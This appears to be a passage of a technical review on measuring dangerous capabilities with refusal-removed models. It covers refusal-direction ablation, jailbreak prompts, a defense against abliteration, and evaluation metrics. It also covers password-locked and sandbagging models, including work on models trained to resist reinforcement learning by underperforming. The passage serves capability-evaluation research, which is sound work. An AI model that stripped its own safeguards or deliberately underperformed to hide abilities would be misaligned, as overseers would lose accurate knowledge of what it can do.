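Of Young's 972 prompts, 772 came from four public collections and 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. The two sources gave opposite results for the Gemma family. Averaged over the three edits that delete directions, Gemma 4 refused 6.8 points less than Gemma 2 on the public prompts but 49.3 points more on the malicious-code prompts. Combining them gives

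(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) ÷ 972 = +4.7 points

On cybersecurity tasks, the edits worked much better on one model than on the other. An evaluator who saw only the combined figure would miss this, because that figure is about the same for both models.

Many edited models refused none of the malicious-code prompts. In the Qwen family, the weight-fitted newer model's refusal rate was 41.3 points higher than the older one's on public prompts but only 7.5 points higher on the code prompts. Young's collection has not been peer reviewed, and 200 prompts on one subject can't show how refusals vary across biology or chemistry. But the Gemma result still shows that an edit's success on one kind of request doesn't guarantee success on another.

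Suppose an evaluator tests a model with its refusals removed on 950 assorted harmful prompts and 50 virology prompts. The model still refuses 2% of the assorted prompts and 60% of the virology ones. Overall, it refuses 49 of the 1,000 prompts, or 4.9%, a rate the evaluator might dismiss as negligible. But the model would refuse more than half the questions on a virology benchmark that provokes refusal as often as those 50 prompts.

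Refusals can also persist on the requests that the original model refused most firmly. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated four reasoning models and scored their answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Of 487 held-out prompts, some of them borderline, between 0.4% and 10.1% still averaged below 0.4, which the researchers counted as refusal. On 24 prompts that all four models had always refused before ablation, the ablated versions of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b averaged only about 0.5 to 0.6. Vague or unfinished answers also lower the score, so a low score doesn't always mean the model refused. Still, the requests an evaluator cares about most are likely to resemble those 24 more than the borderline ones.

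Whether refusals survive can also depend on the format of the question. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, deleting the refusal direction hardly changed the probability a model gave to the correct letter, apparently because the format had left little refusal to remove. When similar questions asked for a written answer, the deletion reduced signs of refusal on items the model had mostly refused. A model with its refusals removed may therefore answer every multiple-choice question but still refuse to write out a procedure, so an evaluator who plans to test written procedures needs to count refusals on those.

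A low average rate of residual refusal is weak evidence of how often a model will refuse on a particular test. The refusal rate on requests that match the test in subject, severity and format is the relevant one.

### What could keep refusals in place

Some refusals survive because rescaling lets part of the deleted direction back into some models. When Young corrected the adjusted edit for this, refusal fell by 4.2 points in Gemma 2, 19.9 in Gemma 4, 3.1 in OLMo 2 and 7.5 in OLMo 3.1. Most of the refusals that had survived the adjusted edit in OLMo 3.1 remained after the correction.

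Another explanation is that refusal uses several directions and the edit misses some of them. Joad and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they deleted the safety direction and some refusals unrelated to safety survived. But when they deleted a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories of refusal, it suppressed refusal broadly, including most of the refusals that had survived. Their survival therefore depended partly on which examples the researchers used to find the direction.

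Not every refusal that survives the removal hides an ability. A model may decline because it can't do the task, in which case forcing it to answer would produce a wrong answer. An evaluator who treats every refusal as withheld knowledge would overestimate the model's capability.

Safety training can also create several directions that each cause refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three Llama and Gemma models that received a special form of safety training. After this training, adding any one of four to six directions made each model refuse at least a fifth of harmless requests. Only two or three of the directions in each model brought compliance below 10%. These results don't show how much refusal would remain if someone deleted one of the directions.

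Young did not measure how many directions the edited models used for refusal, but the table allows a rough comparison. Deleting four directions left less refusal than the plain one-direction edit in all eight models, as expected if models use several directions for refusal. The adjusted edit also deletes only one direction, yet it left less refusal than the four-direction edit in six of the eight. The number of directions deleted is clearly not all that matters, but the edits differ in other ways too, so this doesn't rule out that the models use several directions for refusal.

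Later layers might also compensate for the edit by rebuilding a refusal signal that earlier layers no longer supply. The rebuilt signal would have to use a different direction if the edit stops every layer from writing along the original one, but layers that were edited only lightly could restore the original. Both are possible because Young's searches varied the strength of the edit between layers. Young cites compensation seen in other ablation studies and a 2025 experiment by Xie and colleagues in which models trained with the direction randomly deleted learned to rebuild refusal. For the models in the table, compensation is a conjecture, and testing it would require recording their activations layer by layer to see whether a refusal signal reappears.

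Models that reason in writing can also come to refuse while reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues had unedited models write five chains of thought for each prompt and then five answers from each chain. Answers varied less within a single chain than across all chains, which would not happen if the models had settled on refusing or complying before they began to reason. In gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation of the compliance score was 0.045 across all answers to a prompt and 0.003 across answers from the same chain. For prompts where the chain mattered most, the first sentence of the chain often determined whether a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs would refuse, while in gpt-oss-20b the outcome was determined more gradually.

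The researchers also computed one refusal direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought. The two generally had low cosine similarity, so deleting one could leave much of the other. The small Llama model still refused 10.1% of the 487 held-out prompts after the prompt direction was deleted, but only 0.4% after the reasoning direction was deleted. The choice of direction made much less difference in the other three models. These experiments show that written reasoning affects refusal in unedited models. Decisions made while reasoning could plausibly also explain some of the refusals that survive ablation, but the researchers didn't trace individual refusals back to the reasoning.

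Young switched off written reasoning, so it can't explain the refusals in Young's table. Those models' refusal rates could be higher or lower with it on.

### Models that learned to refuse at length

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal hard to remove. They suspected that ablation works because most refusals are short and alike, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. So they trained three small models on longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. The training set contained 4,289 of these and 5,711 ordinary helpful replies. They then ablated each model, choosing the direction that reduced refusal most while keeping over 70% of responses coherent. The table gives the results before and after ablation.

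| | Harmful requests refused | Coherent responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 100% | 47.5% → 46.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, extended refusals | 100% → 92.7% | 100% → 89.1% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 100% | 65.6% → 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusals | 100% → 90.9% | 100% → 98.7% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 100% | 60.9% → 59.6% |
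| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusals | 100% → 96.7% | 100% → 96.2% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

All three models with extended refusals kept refusing more than 90% of harmful requests but lost some coherence, which the ordinary models did not. Two of them also lost much more on MMLU than their ordinary counterparts, while the third, Qwen2.5-3B, lost slightly less. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the Llama model's fall from 46.4% to 41.8% removed about a fifth of its score above chance.

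Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that refusal had become intertwined with the model's general function. Of the many directions they tried, those that removed more refusal also tended to lower both MMLU scores and the probability the model assigned to ordinary text. Young cites related evidence from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where more varied refusal openings spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and made single-direction ablation less effective.

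Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced it by about 29 to 34 units in the ordinary models but only 8 to 14 in the others, and they argue that the remaining distance explains why those models could still refuse. The Llama results don't fit this explanation well. After ablation, the distance was 61 in the model that refused 92.7% of requests and 83 in the one that refused 20.7%, so the remaining distance can't be what decides whether a model refuses.

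Where the refusal comes in the response may matter too. An extended refusal begins with a neutral description, so at the end of the prompt the model is about to describe the topic and will decline only later. A direction taken from the prompt might miss part of the refusal, as it can in a reasoning model. The measurement may also overstate how many refusals survived. The judge sorted responses into safe and unsafe, so an ablated model that gave the neutral overview and stopped could count as refusing even if it never declined.

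With these qualifications, the experiment is good evidence that safety training can entangle refusal with a model's other abilities. An ablated model's score would then be too low both because the model still refuses and because it has become less capable. Trying harder to remove the refusals could make the score a worse guide to the original model. Developers might cause this entanglement unintentionally. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety policies before answering. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation damaged reasoning models, and concluded that these models' refusals are harder to separate from general ability than those of ordinary chat models. They did not test whether the safety training was responsible.

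## Answers that comply but hold back

An evaluator can at least count open refusals. A model can also hold back within an answer, where a refusal count doesn't register it.

### Four answers that all count as compliance

Suppose someone asks four models how to bake a plain white loaf.

- A *full answer* gives 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of dried yeast. It explains how long to knead the dough, how to tell when it has risen, and how long to bake it at what temperature.
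- A *full answer with disclaimers* contains the same recipe, plus warnings that ovens cause burns and that people with coeliac disease should avoid wheat.
- A *diluted answer* tells the reader to mix flour, water, salt and yeast, let the dough rise and bake it until done. The model knows the quantities but leaves them out.
- A *confident wrong answer* is as detailed as the full one but calls for 100 g of salt, enough to ruin the loaf, because the model doesn't know the right amount.

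None of the four models refused, so their refusal rate is 0%. The diluted answer, which leaves out the quantities, and the wrong one, which makes one up, would both fail a test of whether a beginner could bake good bread from them. Of those two models, only the one that gave the diluted answer has the ability that the test measures.

An answer doesn't always show whether the model lacks knowledge or is holding it back. A model might give a vague recipe because it doesn't know the quantities, and a model that knows them might still give false ones. Young cites a 2026 preprint by Russinovich on a defence that trains models to give false details in this way. Someone can still remove such a model's refusals, but it then falsifies most of its answers to hazardous requests.

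Some researchers sort responses into finer categories than "refused" and "complied". *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of models that accept images, describes one scheme that separates direct refusals, soft refusals and refusals that help anyway. Another separates refusing from reframing, in which the model answers but changes the terms of the question. The study's own judges label only refusal and harm, so they would miss a shift from answering to reframing unless it changed one of those labels. Finer categories would catch more evasive answers, but a wrong recipe would still count as a straightforward answer.

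### Judges agree less about edited models

Ablation also makes it harder to say which responses are refusals. Young labelled the same responses in two ways, by searching the whole text for any of 33 stock refusal phrases and by running the WildGuard classifier. Cohen's κ (kappa) measures how far two such methods agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which the methods agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall refusal rate but assigned its labels at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

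On the ten original models, the phrase search labelled 82.8% of responses as refusals and WildGuard labelled 80.2%. The two methods agreed on 91.7% of responses. Random labels at those rates would agree on 0.828 × 0.802 + 0.172 × 0.198, or 69.8%, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was (0.917 − 0.698) ÷ (1 − 0.698), or 0.73. On the 32 edited models in the main study, the methods agreed on 71.8% of responses, where chance would give 52.8%, and κ fell to 0.40.

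κ can fall simply because one label becomes rare, which makes chance agreement more likely. In the eight edited models that other people had published, WildGuard found only 6.4% refusals. The two methods agreed on 78.6% of those responses, more than on the 32 models above, but κ was only 0.18. Rarity doesn't explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.40, though. Chance agreement went down between those two groups, and the methods gave different labels to 28% of responses instead of 8%.

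Answers with disclaimers seem to cause much of the disagreement between the phrase search and WildGuard. Young found that the phrase search picked up safety warnings late in long answers that WildGuard counted as compliance. Across all 42 edited models, 20,813 responses reached the 512-token limit. Of these, the phrase search alone labeled 4,505 as refusals, while WildGuard alone labeled 819 as refusals. Among the 20,011 responses that ended before the limit, the counts were much closer, at 2,998 for the phrase search alone and 3,240 for WildGuard alone. An evaluator who relied on the phrase search could therefore mistake a full answer with disclaimers for a refusal.

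WildGuard agreed much better with a second model-based judge, Qwen3Guard (κ = 0.82). This is only partly reassuring, because two judges can make the same mistakes. In earlier work that Young cites, agreement with human labels was κ = 0.37 for phrase matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. Without human labels for the edited models' responses, we can't tell which method was right where the methods disagreed. WildGuard could be wrong, since a hand check in another study found that a language-model judge counted too many refusals among answers with disclaimers.

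Young also used a classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to judge whether each response carried out the request. In the main study, WildGuard labelled 32.3% of responses as refusals, leaving 67.7% that appeared to comply. The HarmBench classifier labelled 75.1% of those as harmful, or about 51% of all responses (0.677 × 0.751). The other 17% that appeared to comply could be diluted answers, harmless reframings, failed attempts or the classifier's mistakes. Very few of them were broken text, because at most 0.6% of any model's responses were empty, repetitive or unreadable.

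An answer labeled "harmful" may still be wrong or incomplete. Across all 42 edited models, 65.8% of the non-refused responses reached the 512-token limit, which is under 400 words, so many were unfinished. A bread recipe cut off at that point might lack the oven temperature even if the model was about to state it. The limit matters less for counting refusals, which usually come early, but it makes these responses poor evidence of how much the models could have told the user.

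### A security test in which compliance rose more than the score

*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Deleting a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised a security-task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young cites this result as evidence that compliance is not the same as competence.

The two figures come from different prompts. The security score covers 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code. Unsafe compliance covers 10 misuse requests, and a response counted as unsafe if it didn't refuse and contained procedural language. The rise to 0.47 therefore shows that the models became more willing to answer misuse requests, but it doesn't measure how good those answers were.

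The models refused few of the defensive tasks even before their refusals were removed. Across 90 responses (three models on 30 tasks each), refusals fell from about 15 (17%) to 10 (11%). If refusals scored zero and all five newly attempted tasks received full marks, the average score would rise by 5 ÷ 90, or about 0.06. The actual gain of 0.04 is close to that maximum, so it is not evidence that the newly attempted answers were poor.

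The gain may not have come from deleting the refusal direction. When David and Gervais deleted a random direction instead, refusals fell just as much and the score was 0.47. In a smaller pilot on the same three models, deleting the refusal direction lowered their scores by 0.08 to 0.12.

The edited models still earned only half the marks, either because they lacked the skill or because they were holding back. A further experiment helps distinguish between these explanations. David and Gervais fine-tuned copies of the models on 240 examples of security tasks. The copies then refused none of the test tasks and scored 0.87. The original models had scored 0.46, and full marks on every task they refused would have added only 0.17, for a total of 0.63. At least 0.24 of the improvement must therefore have come from better answers to tasks the models had already attempted.

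The fine-tuning examples may have released ability the models were withholding or taught them ability they lacked. They may also have taught the models what a good answer should look like, since responses were scored against a rubric. Withholding seems the least likely explanation, because the tasks were defensive and the original models had attempted most of them. David and Gervais also tested four code repairs by running the code. The original model passed one, while the fine-tuned version passed two, as did a version with four refusal directions deleted and no fine-tuning. Four tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that the rubric scores may exaggerate how much fine-tuning improved the models.

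Young cites another 2026 study, in which Carleo and colleagues removed the refusals from coding models. The models then agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded, which suggests that they lacked the ability.

### Training that teaches partial answers

Some safety training teaches a model to leave details out of its answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes one such method, which OpenAI adopted for GPT-5 in August 2025. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. If it can't safely fulfil even part of a request, it refuses and suggests alternatives. For requests in between, it gives a "safe completion", which offers general guidance without operational detail.

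Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. One grader scores the response's helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, *s*, on the same scale. The reward is their product:

reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a borderline request could receive a detailed answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, a general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, or a bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the overview. For example, OpenAI's policy for such cases allows a broad summary of well-known car theft methods, but not instructions that would make a theft easier.

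In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the specifications of a circuit to set off fireworks. OpenAI's older model o3, trained to either comply or refuse, gave the figures. GPT-5 declined to give them but offered safety standards to consult and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. If GPT-5 could have worked out the numbers, the template was a weaker answer than it could have given.

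OpenAI also compared two experimental models that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use requests, where the answer could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Many biology and cybersecurity questions are dual-use, so the training changes what models say on the subjects evaluators most want to test.

Removing a model's refusals might not remove its habit of giving partial answers. The refusal direction may not include whatever makes the model omit details if the requests used to find it are ones the model either refuses outright or answers fully. Searches that tune an edit by counting refusals don't help, since turning a refusal into a vague overview counts as a success. Anti-refusal fine-tuning could break the habit if the example replies are detailed, but vague replies would reinforce it.

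Deleting the refusal direction could also weaken the habit of leaving out detail, since both behaviors may depend on the same internal signal. On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to comply still recognize harm, and this recognition could lead them to omit detail. The claim that safe-completion habits survive refusal removal is an inference from how the two kinds of training work, not an experimental result.

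### When the ability to write harmful answers is damaged

A model can also fail to write a hazardous answer for a reason other than reluctance or ignorance. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that models use to produce harmful answers. They collected harmful responses from jailbroken versions of Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then scored each weight W by

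I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L = −ln p(response | prompt) is the loss on a harmful response. The derivative ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I, so a negative score marks a weight that makes the harmful response more likely. The researchers averaged the scores over many responses and set the most negative weights to zero, sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks. They removed only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

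The pruned models gave far fewer usable harmful answers, even after the researchers also disabled their refusals. With refusals disabled, they often produced incoherent text. They kept most of their general abilities, with the largest drop in following instructions, and could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Pruning the weights behind refusal instead impaired refusal without reducing the models' ability to produce harmful answers. Refusal and the production of harmful answers depend on largely different weights, so a model that has stopped refusing may still be unable to write out hazardous information it contains.

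Fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, which suggests that much of the knowledge had survived. But in some cases the retrained models copied the structure of a harmful answer without usable substance. An evaluator could mistake such answers for deliberate vagueness, but they resulted from damage to the model's ability to produce the content.

Orgad and colleagues caused this damage on purpose, and the unpruned models scored much higher for harmful content when only their refusals were disabled. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary refusal removal has the same effect, but it does show that changing very few weights can severely degrade hazardous answers while barely affecting general benchmarks. If an edit meant to remove refusals happened to change those weights, an evaluator who checked only general ability would probably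 miss the damage.

The separation between refusing and giving harmful answers seems to develop during safety training. In successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, pruning could impair harmful answers independently of refusal only once developers had trained the model to prefer some responses over others. This selective damage is therefore possible specifically in safety-trained models, which are the models evaluators need stand-ins for.

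### Telling withholding from ignorance

Matched harmless tasks help show whether a model is holding back, because nothing in them should trigger it. In an invented example, experts mark long written answers out of ten, some on hazardous laboratory procedures and others on harmless procedures that need the same skills. The original model refuses the hazardous tasks, so it has an average mark only for the harmless ones. The model with its refusals removed has an average mark for each kind, which makes three marks to compare.

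| Original model, harmless tasks | Refusal-removed model, harmless tasks | Refusal-removed model, hazardous tasks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Full answers |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | Withholding, or a problem limited to hazardous subjects |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Capability loss from the removal |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Lack of skill in the original model |

A drop from 8 on the harmless tasks to 4 on the hazardous ones does not by itself prove that a model is holding back. A model with filtered training data, such as gpt-oss, might do well on ordinary biology but badly on hazardous biology because it never learned the hazardous material. The damage that Orgad and colleagues caused would produce a similar drop.

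Experts can narrow down the cause by recording omissions and errors separately. The diluted bread recipe loses marks for missing quantities, and the confident wrong one for a false quantity. Almost anyone can see that a quantity is missing, but it takes a baker to see that 100 g of salt is far too much. If most of the faults are errors, that suggests the model lacks the knowledge. If most are omissions, that suggests it is withholding, particularly if it includes that kind of detail in its harmless answers. Experts should give a full answer the same marks with or without disclaimers.

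A model may also omit a detail because it is unsure of it. To check whether the model knows the missing facts, the evaluator can ask about them in multiple-choice form, which gives it little opportunity to refuse. Multiple-choice questions are also easier than written answers, so the evaluator should make the same comparison on harmless tasks. Suppose the model picks the right option for 80% of the facts that the hazardous procedures require but includes only 40% of them in its written answers, while on the harmless procedures the figures are 85% and 75%. If the tasks are well matched, the easier format explains only about 10 points of the 40-point gap on the hazardous tasks.

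The other 30 points suggest that the model has more knowledge of the hazardous procedures than its written answers contain. They don't show whether the model still withholds information or its ability to write such answers was damaged, but in either case the written score understates its knowledge. If the model had picked the right option only 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four, a lack of knowledge would better explain its low written score.

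## Experiments in which the true ability is known

The comparisons described so far are all indirect. Nobody can directly measure how the original model would score on the hazardous test if it tried, because it refuses to answer. Even a full answer can be hard to mark, since few people can judge whether a weapon design would work.

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing a skill that is harmless and easy to score, such as arithmetic. They measure a model's ability, make the model refuse to use the skill or hide it, remove that barrier, and measure again. The first score is the known ability, so any shortfall in the second is the ability that the removal failed to restore.

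### Calculating the recovered share

The recovered share is

recovered score ÷ known score

Stand-ins A and B in the earlier example each scored 567 when the original could answer 700, so each recovered 567 ÷ 700, or 81%, of the original's ability. In a real evaluation, nobody would know the 700. When researchers do know it, they can separate damage from reluctance, as long as the reluctance shows up as open refusal. A got 63% of its attempts right and B got 70%, while the original's known score is 70%. On the questions they attempted, A therefore recovered 90% of the known score and B recovered all of it.

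On a four-option test, guessing alone scores about 25%, so the share corrected for guessing is

(recovered score − 25%) ÷ (known score − 25%)

If a model's known score is 80% and it scores 58% after its refusals are removed, the plain share is 58 ÷ 80, or 72.5%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores gives a corrected share of 33 ÷ 55, or 60%. Without the correction, a model that had lost all its knowledge would still have a share of 25 ÷ 80, or 31%. The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options. It isn't needed for problems that require the model to work out a number.

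A recovered share above 100% means either that the removal added ability or that the known score was too low to begin with.

### Models made to refuse mathematics

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, ran this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They used grade-school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, and made the models refuse one subject or the other, either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning. The 70B model normally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems, but it refused 99.6% of them under the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. The researchers then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and measured the "jailbreak tax", which is the fraction of the known score that a model loses, counting only the questions it answers.

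Fine-tuning the models to answer again reduced their accuracy very little. The loss from prompting methods ranged from almost none to 92% of the original accuracy on mathematics, which would take the 70B model from 93.9% to under 8%. The largest losses came from methods in which a second language model rewrites the request. A loss as large as 92% was hardly possible on the biosecurity questions, because the 70B model's known score there was 79.2% and random guessing would reduce it by only 68%.

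The prompts caused the losses, rather than the refusal training. The standing instruction didn't change the model's weights, so it can't have destroyed any skill, and a contrary instruction was enough to restore the full score. Two methods could get past about the same number of refusals and differ greatly in accuracy, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that the ability has come back.

The good result for fine-tuning is close to a best case because Nikolić and colleagues trained the models on questions with correct answers from the refused subject. Someone evaluating hazardous skills may not have such examples, and using them could teach the model answers it never knew. The experiment didn't include ablation.

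Newer models seem to lose less capability from jailbreak prompts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on biology and other science questions. Average losses ranged from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger Llama models. The Claude models lost more on a test that requires a lot of reasoning (21.8% on average) than on one that mostly requires recall (12.0%). The questions were harmless, so these figures measure the side effects of the prompts, not the effect of removing a real refusal.

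### Ability hidden behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hide a skill without refusing. They fine-tuned each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Each model's score with the password is its known ability. Without the password, the model still attempts every question but does badly, so it is more like a model that gives diluted answers than one that refuses.

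The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password. On programming and mathematics, where answers are long, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, where each answer is one letter, this took a few hundred demonstrations. A letter gives the model much less information about how it should be answering than a worked solution does, and is easier to memorise.

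Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, supplied them, the locked models scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their known scores. This is a problem for hazardous subjects, where evaluators may be unable or unwilling to write expert answers. On a fourth task, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, the models stayed far below their known scores even with good demonstrations, probably because they couldn't imitate them well.

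Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score the model's own attempts. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming, but it did worse in mathematics when the model was imitating one that almost never solved a problem, because training has nothing to reward if no attempt succeeds. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow strategies for underperforming. Reinforcement learning failed to bring back the models' biosecurity skills, but fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations quickly restored them. They modelled their biosecurity tests on the work of Wallace and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from gpt-oss. The result shows that a score that doesn't rise under reinforcement learning can't rule out hidden ability, though it doesn't suggest that gpt-oss was hiding any.

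### Removing refusals without recovering the skill

Training a model to stop refusing can fail to reveal a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models, two of them password-locked to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming. It trained the models to comply with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero, but test scores didn't rise, and on most tests they fell. The training examples had little to do with the tests, and Taylor and colleagues think examples more like the tests would be more likely to help.

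Training on one correct demonstration of the test itself restored the hidden ability in both locked models. It also raised the scores of some models with no hidden ability, including a 10-point rise on a graduate-level science test. In noughts and crosses, the demonstration supplied the ability that the test was meant to measure. The opponent always played the same replies, so models could repeat the moves from the one winning game they were trained on, and most scored nearly 100%.

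One locked model underperformed only on a hacking test. The password raised its score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The demonstration may have taught the model some of the skill behind the extra 22 or so points. The researchers also trained for many rounds and kept the version that scored best on the test, which favours lucky scores. Or the password may not have restored the model's full ability, in which case 13 points is an underestimate of what the lock suppressed. An evaluator who saw only the 35-point gain could therefore have misjudged the lock's effect.

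### Why deleting a direction can fail

Ablation has a counterpart in these experiments. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, password-locked eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models so that they answered school science questions wrongly without the password. They then found the direction in each model's activations that separates its locked state from its unlocked one, and deleted it at a few selected layers. The operation is the same as in refusal ablation, but the direction is different. They measured the share of the gap that each method recovered:

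(recovered score − locked score) ÷ (known score − locked score)

Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% of the gap in all eleven models. Deletion recovered about 66% on average, but the results ranged from 6% to 101%. The table shows the averages for the four Qwen2.5 models.

| | Gap | Recovered by fine-tuning | Recovered by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 points | 102% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 points | 101% | 97% |
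| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 points | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 points | 100% | 6% |

Le and colleagues attribute the failures to a threshold. In the 1.5B model, activations lie at about −28 along the direction when the model is locked and +68 when it is unlocked. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply, with the middle of the rise near +31, about 61% of the way. Deletion sets the value to 0, which is only 29% of the way, so it leaves the model mostly locked. It works well in models whose unlocked value is close to 0. Setting each model's activations to their unlocked value recovered 94–101% of the gap.

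Refusal may work in a similar way. Young's adjusted edit, which preserves the average harmless activation, left fewer refusals than the plain edit in all eight models, although the two edits also differ in other ways.

The 32B model's score shows that it was still locked after deletion. Its gap of 98 points means that it scored at most 2% without the password, and deletion raised that only to about 6–8%. Guessing among four options would have scored about 25%, so the model must still have been using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. Locking would be harder to detect in Greenblatt and colleagues' models, because they imitate the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model.

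Finding the unlocked value requires some examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues could produce these at will because they had the password. An evaluator has no such examples for a subject on which the model always refuses or holds back.

### Do real refusals behave the same way?

A lock that researchers add in a short round of fine-tuning may be shallower than a developer's safety training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes earlier password-locked models as easy to unlock by prompting or further training. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether depth matters by locking some very small models from the start of their training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked afterwards, though the number was still small. But they also point out that their larger models had just been specially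 trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back.

Some password locks largely resist fine-tuning. Le and colleagues further trained a password-locked model so that its activations are disrupted whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since it scored within 4 points of its normal level when given the password. An evaluator without the password would have seen a low score that barely rose with training, and might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

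High recovered shares from simple locks are therefore weak evidence about safety-trained models. Low shares are more worrying, because there is little reason to trust a method on a deeper lock if it can't undo a simple one. Even this is a rough guide, since locks differ in kind as well as depth. Le and colleagues computed a direction from models prompted to underperform and found that it recovered almost nothing in models fine-tuned to underperform.

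Changing the subject mattered much less in their experiments. When the kind of lock stayed the same, a direction computed from school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on hazardous multiple-choice questions. This gives some support for using harmless skills as a guide to hazardous ones. But the same artificial lock hid both skills, and answering a multiple-choice question is easier than writing out a procedure.

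Nikolić and colleagues also tested more realistic refusals, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking while keeping the numbers the same, and Claude's own safety training made it refuse 92.8% of them. To measure its true ability, they reworded the problems again to be about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects. Claude lost up to 26% of that accuracy under the prompting methods. Real safety training therefore doesn't always lead to bigger losses than the artificial kind, though the comparison is loose because the model and problems were different. Nikolić and colleagues didn't fine-tune Claude, so their finding that fine-tuning barely reduces accuracy applies only to artificial refusals.

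Political censorship is another useful test case because developers trained the refusals in and the facts are public. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tests models that refuse questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. In most of them, deleting the direction linked to the censorship ended the refusals, and the models answered correctly. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but didn't answer correctly, and 14% of its responses were generic filler unrelated to the topic. When its safety-refusal direction was deleted, the figure was 2%. The paper concludes that the political edit removed knowledge of the topic along with the refusal. Having the correct answers isn't enough to establish that the original model knew them, but the result is consistent with the earlier concern that a refusal direction may carry part of the subject the evaluator wants to test.

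Hazardous skills may also differ from harmless ones in ways that locking arithmetic cannot reproduce. Filtering the training data may have left gaps in a model's hazardous knowledge, and Orgad and colleagues showed that a model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers while keeping most of its other skills. Recovering a high share of the arithmetic ability would not rule out either problem.

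## Helpful-only models trained by developers

Ablation and anti-refusal fine-tuning both start from a model that has already learned to refuse. A developer can instead use its training data and copies of the model saved at different points in training to make a helpful-only model that never went through harmlessness training. It can also run that model and the released one on the same tests. Both advantages should make the helpful-only model a better stand-in for the released one, but how much better depends on how the developer makes it, and developers publish little about that.

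### How a developer makes one

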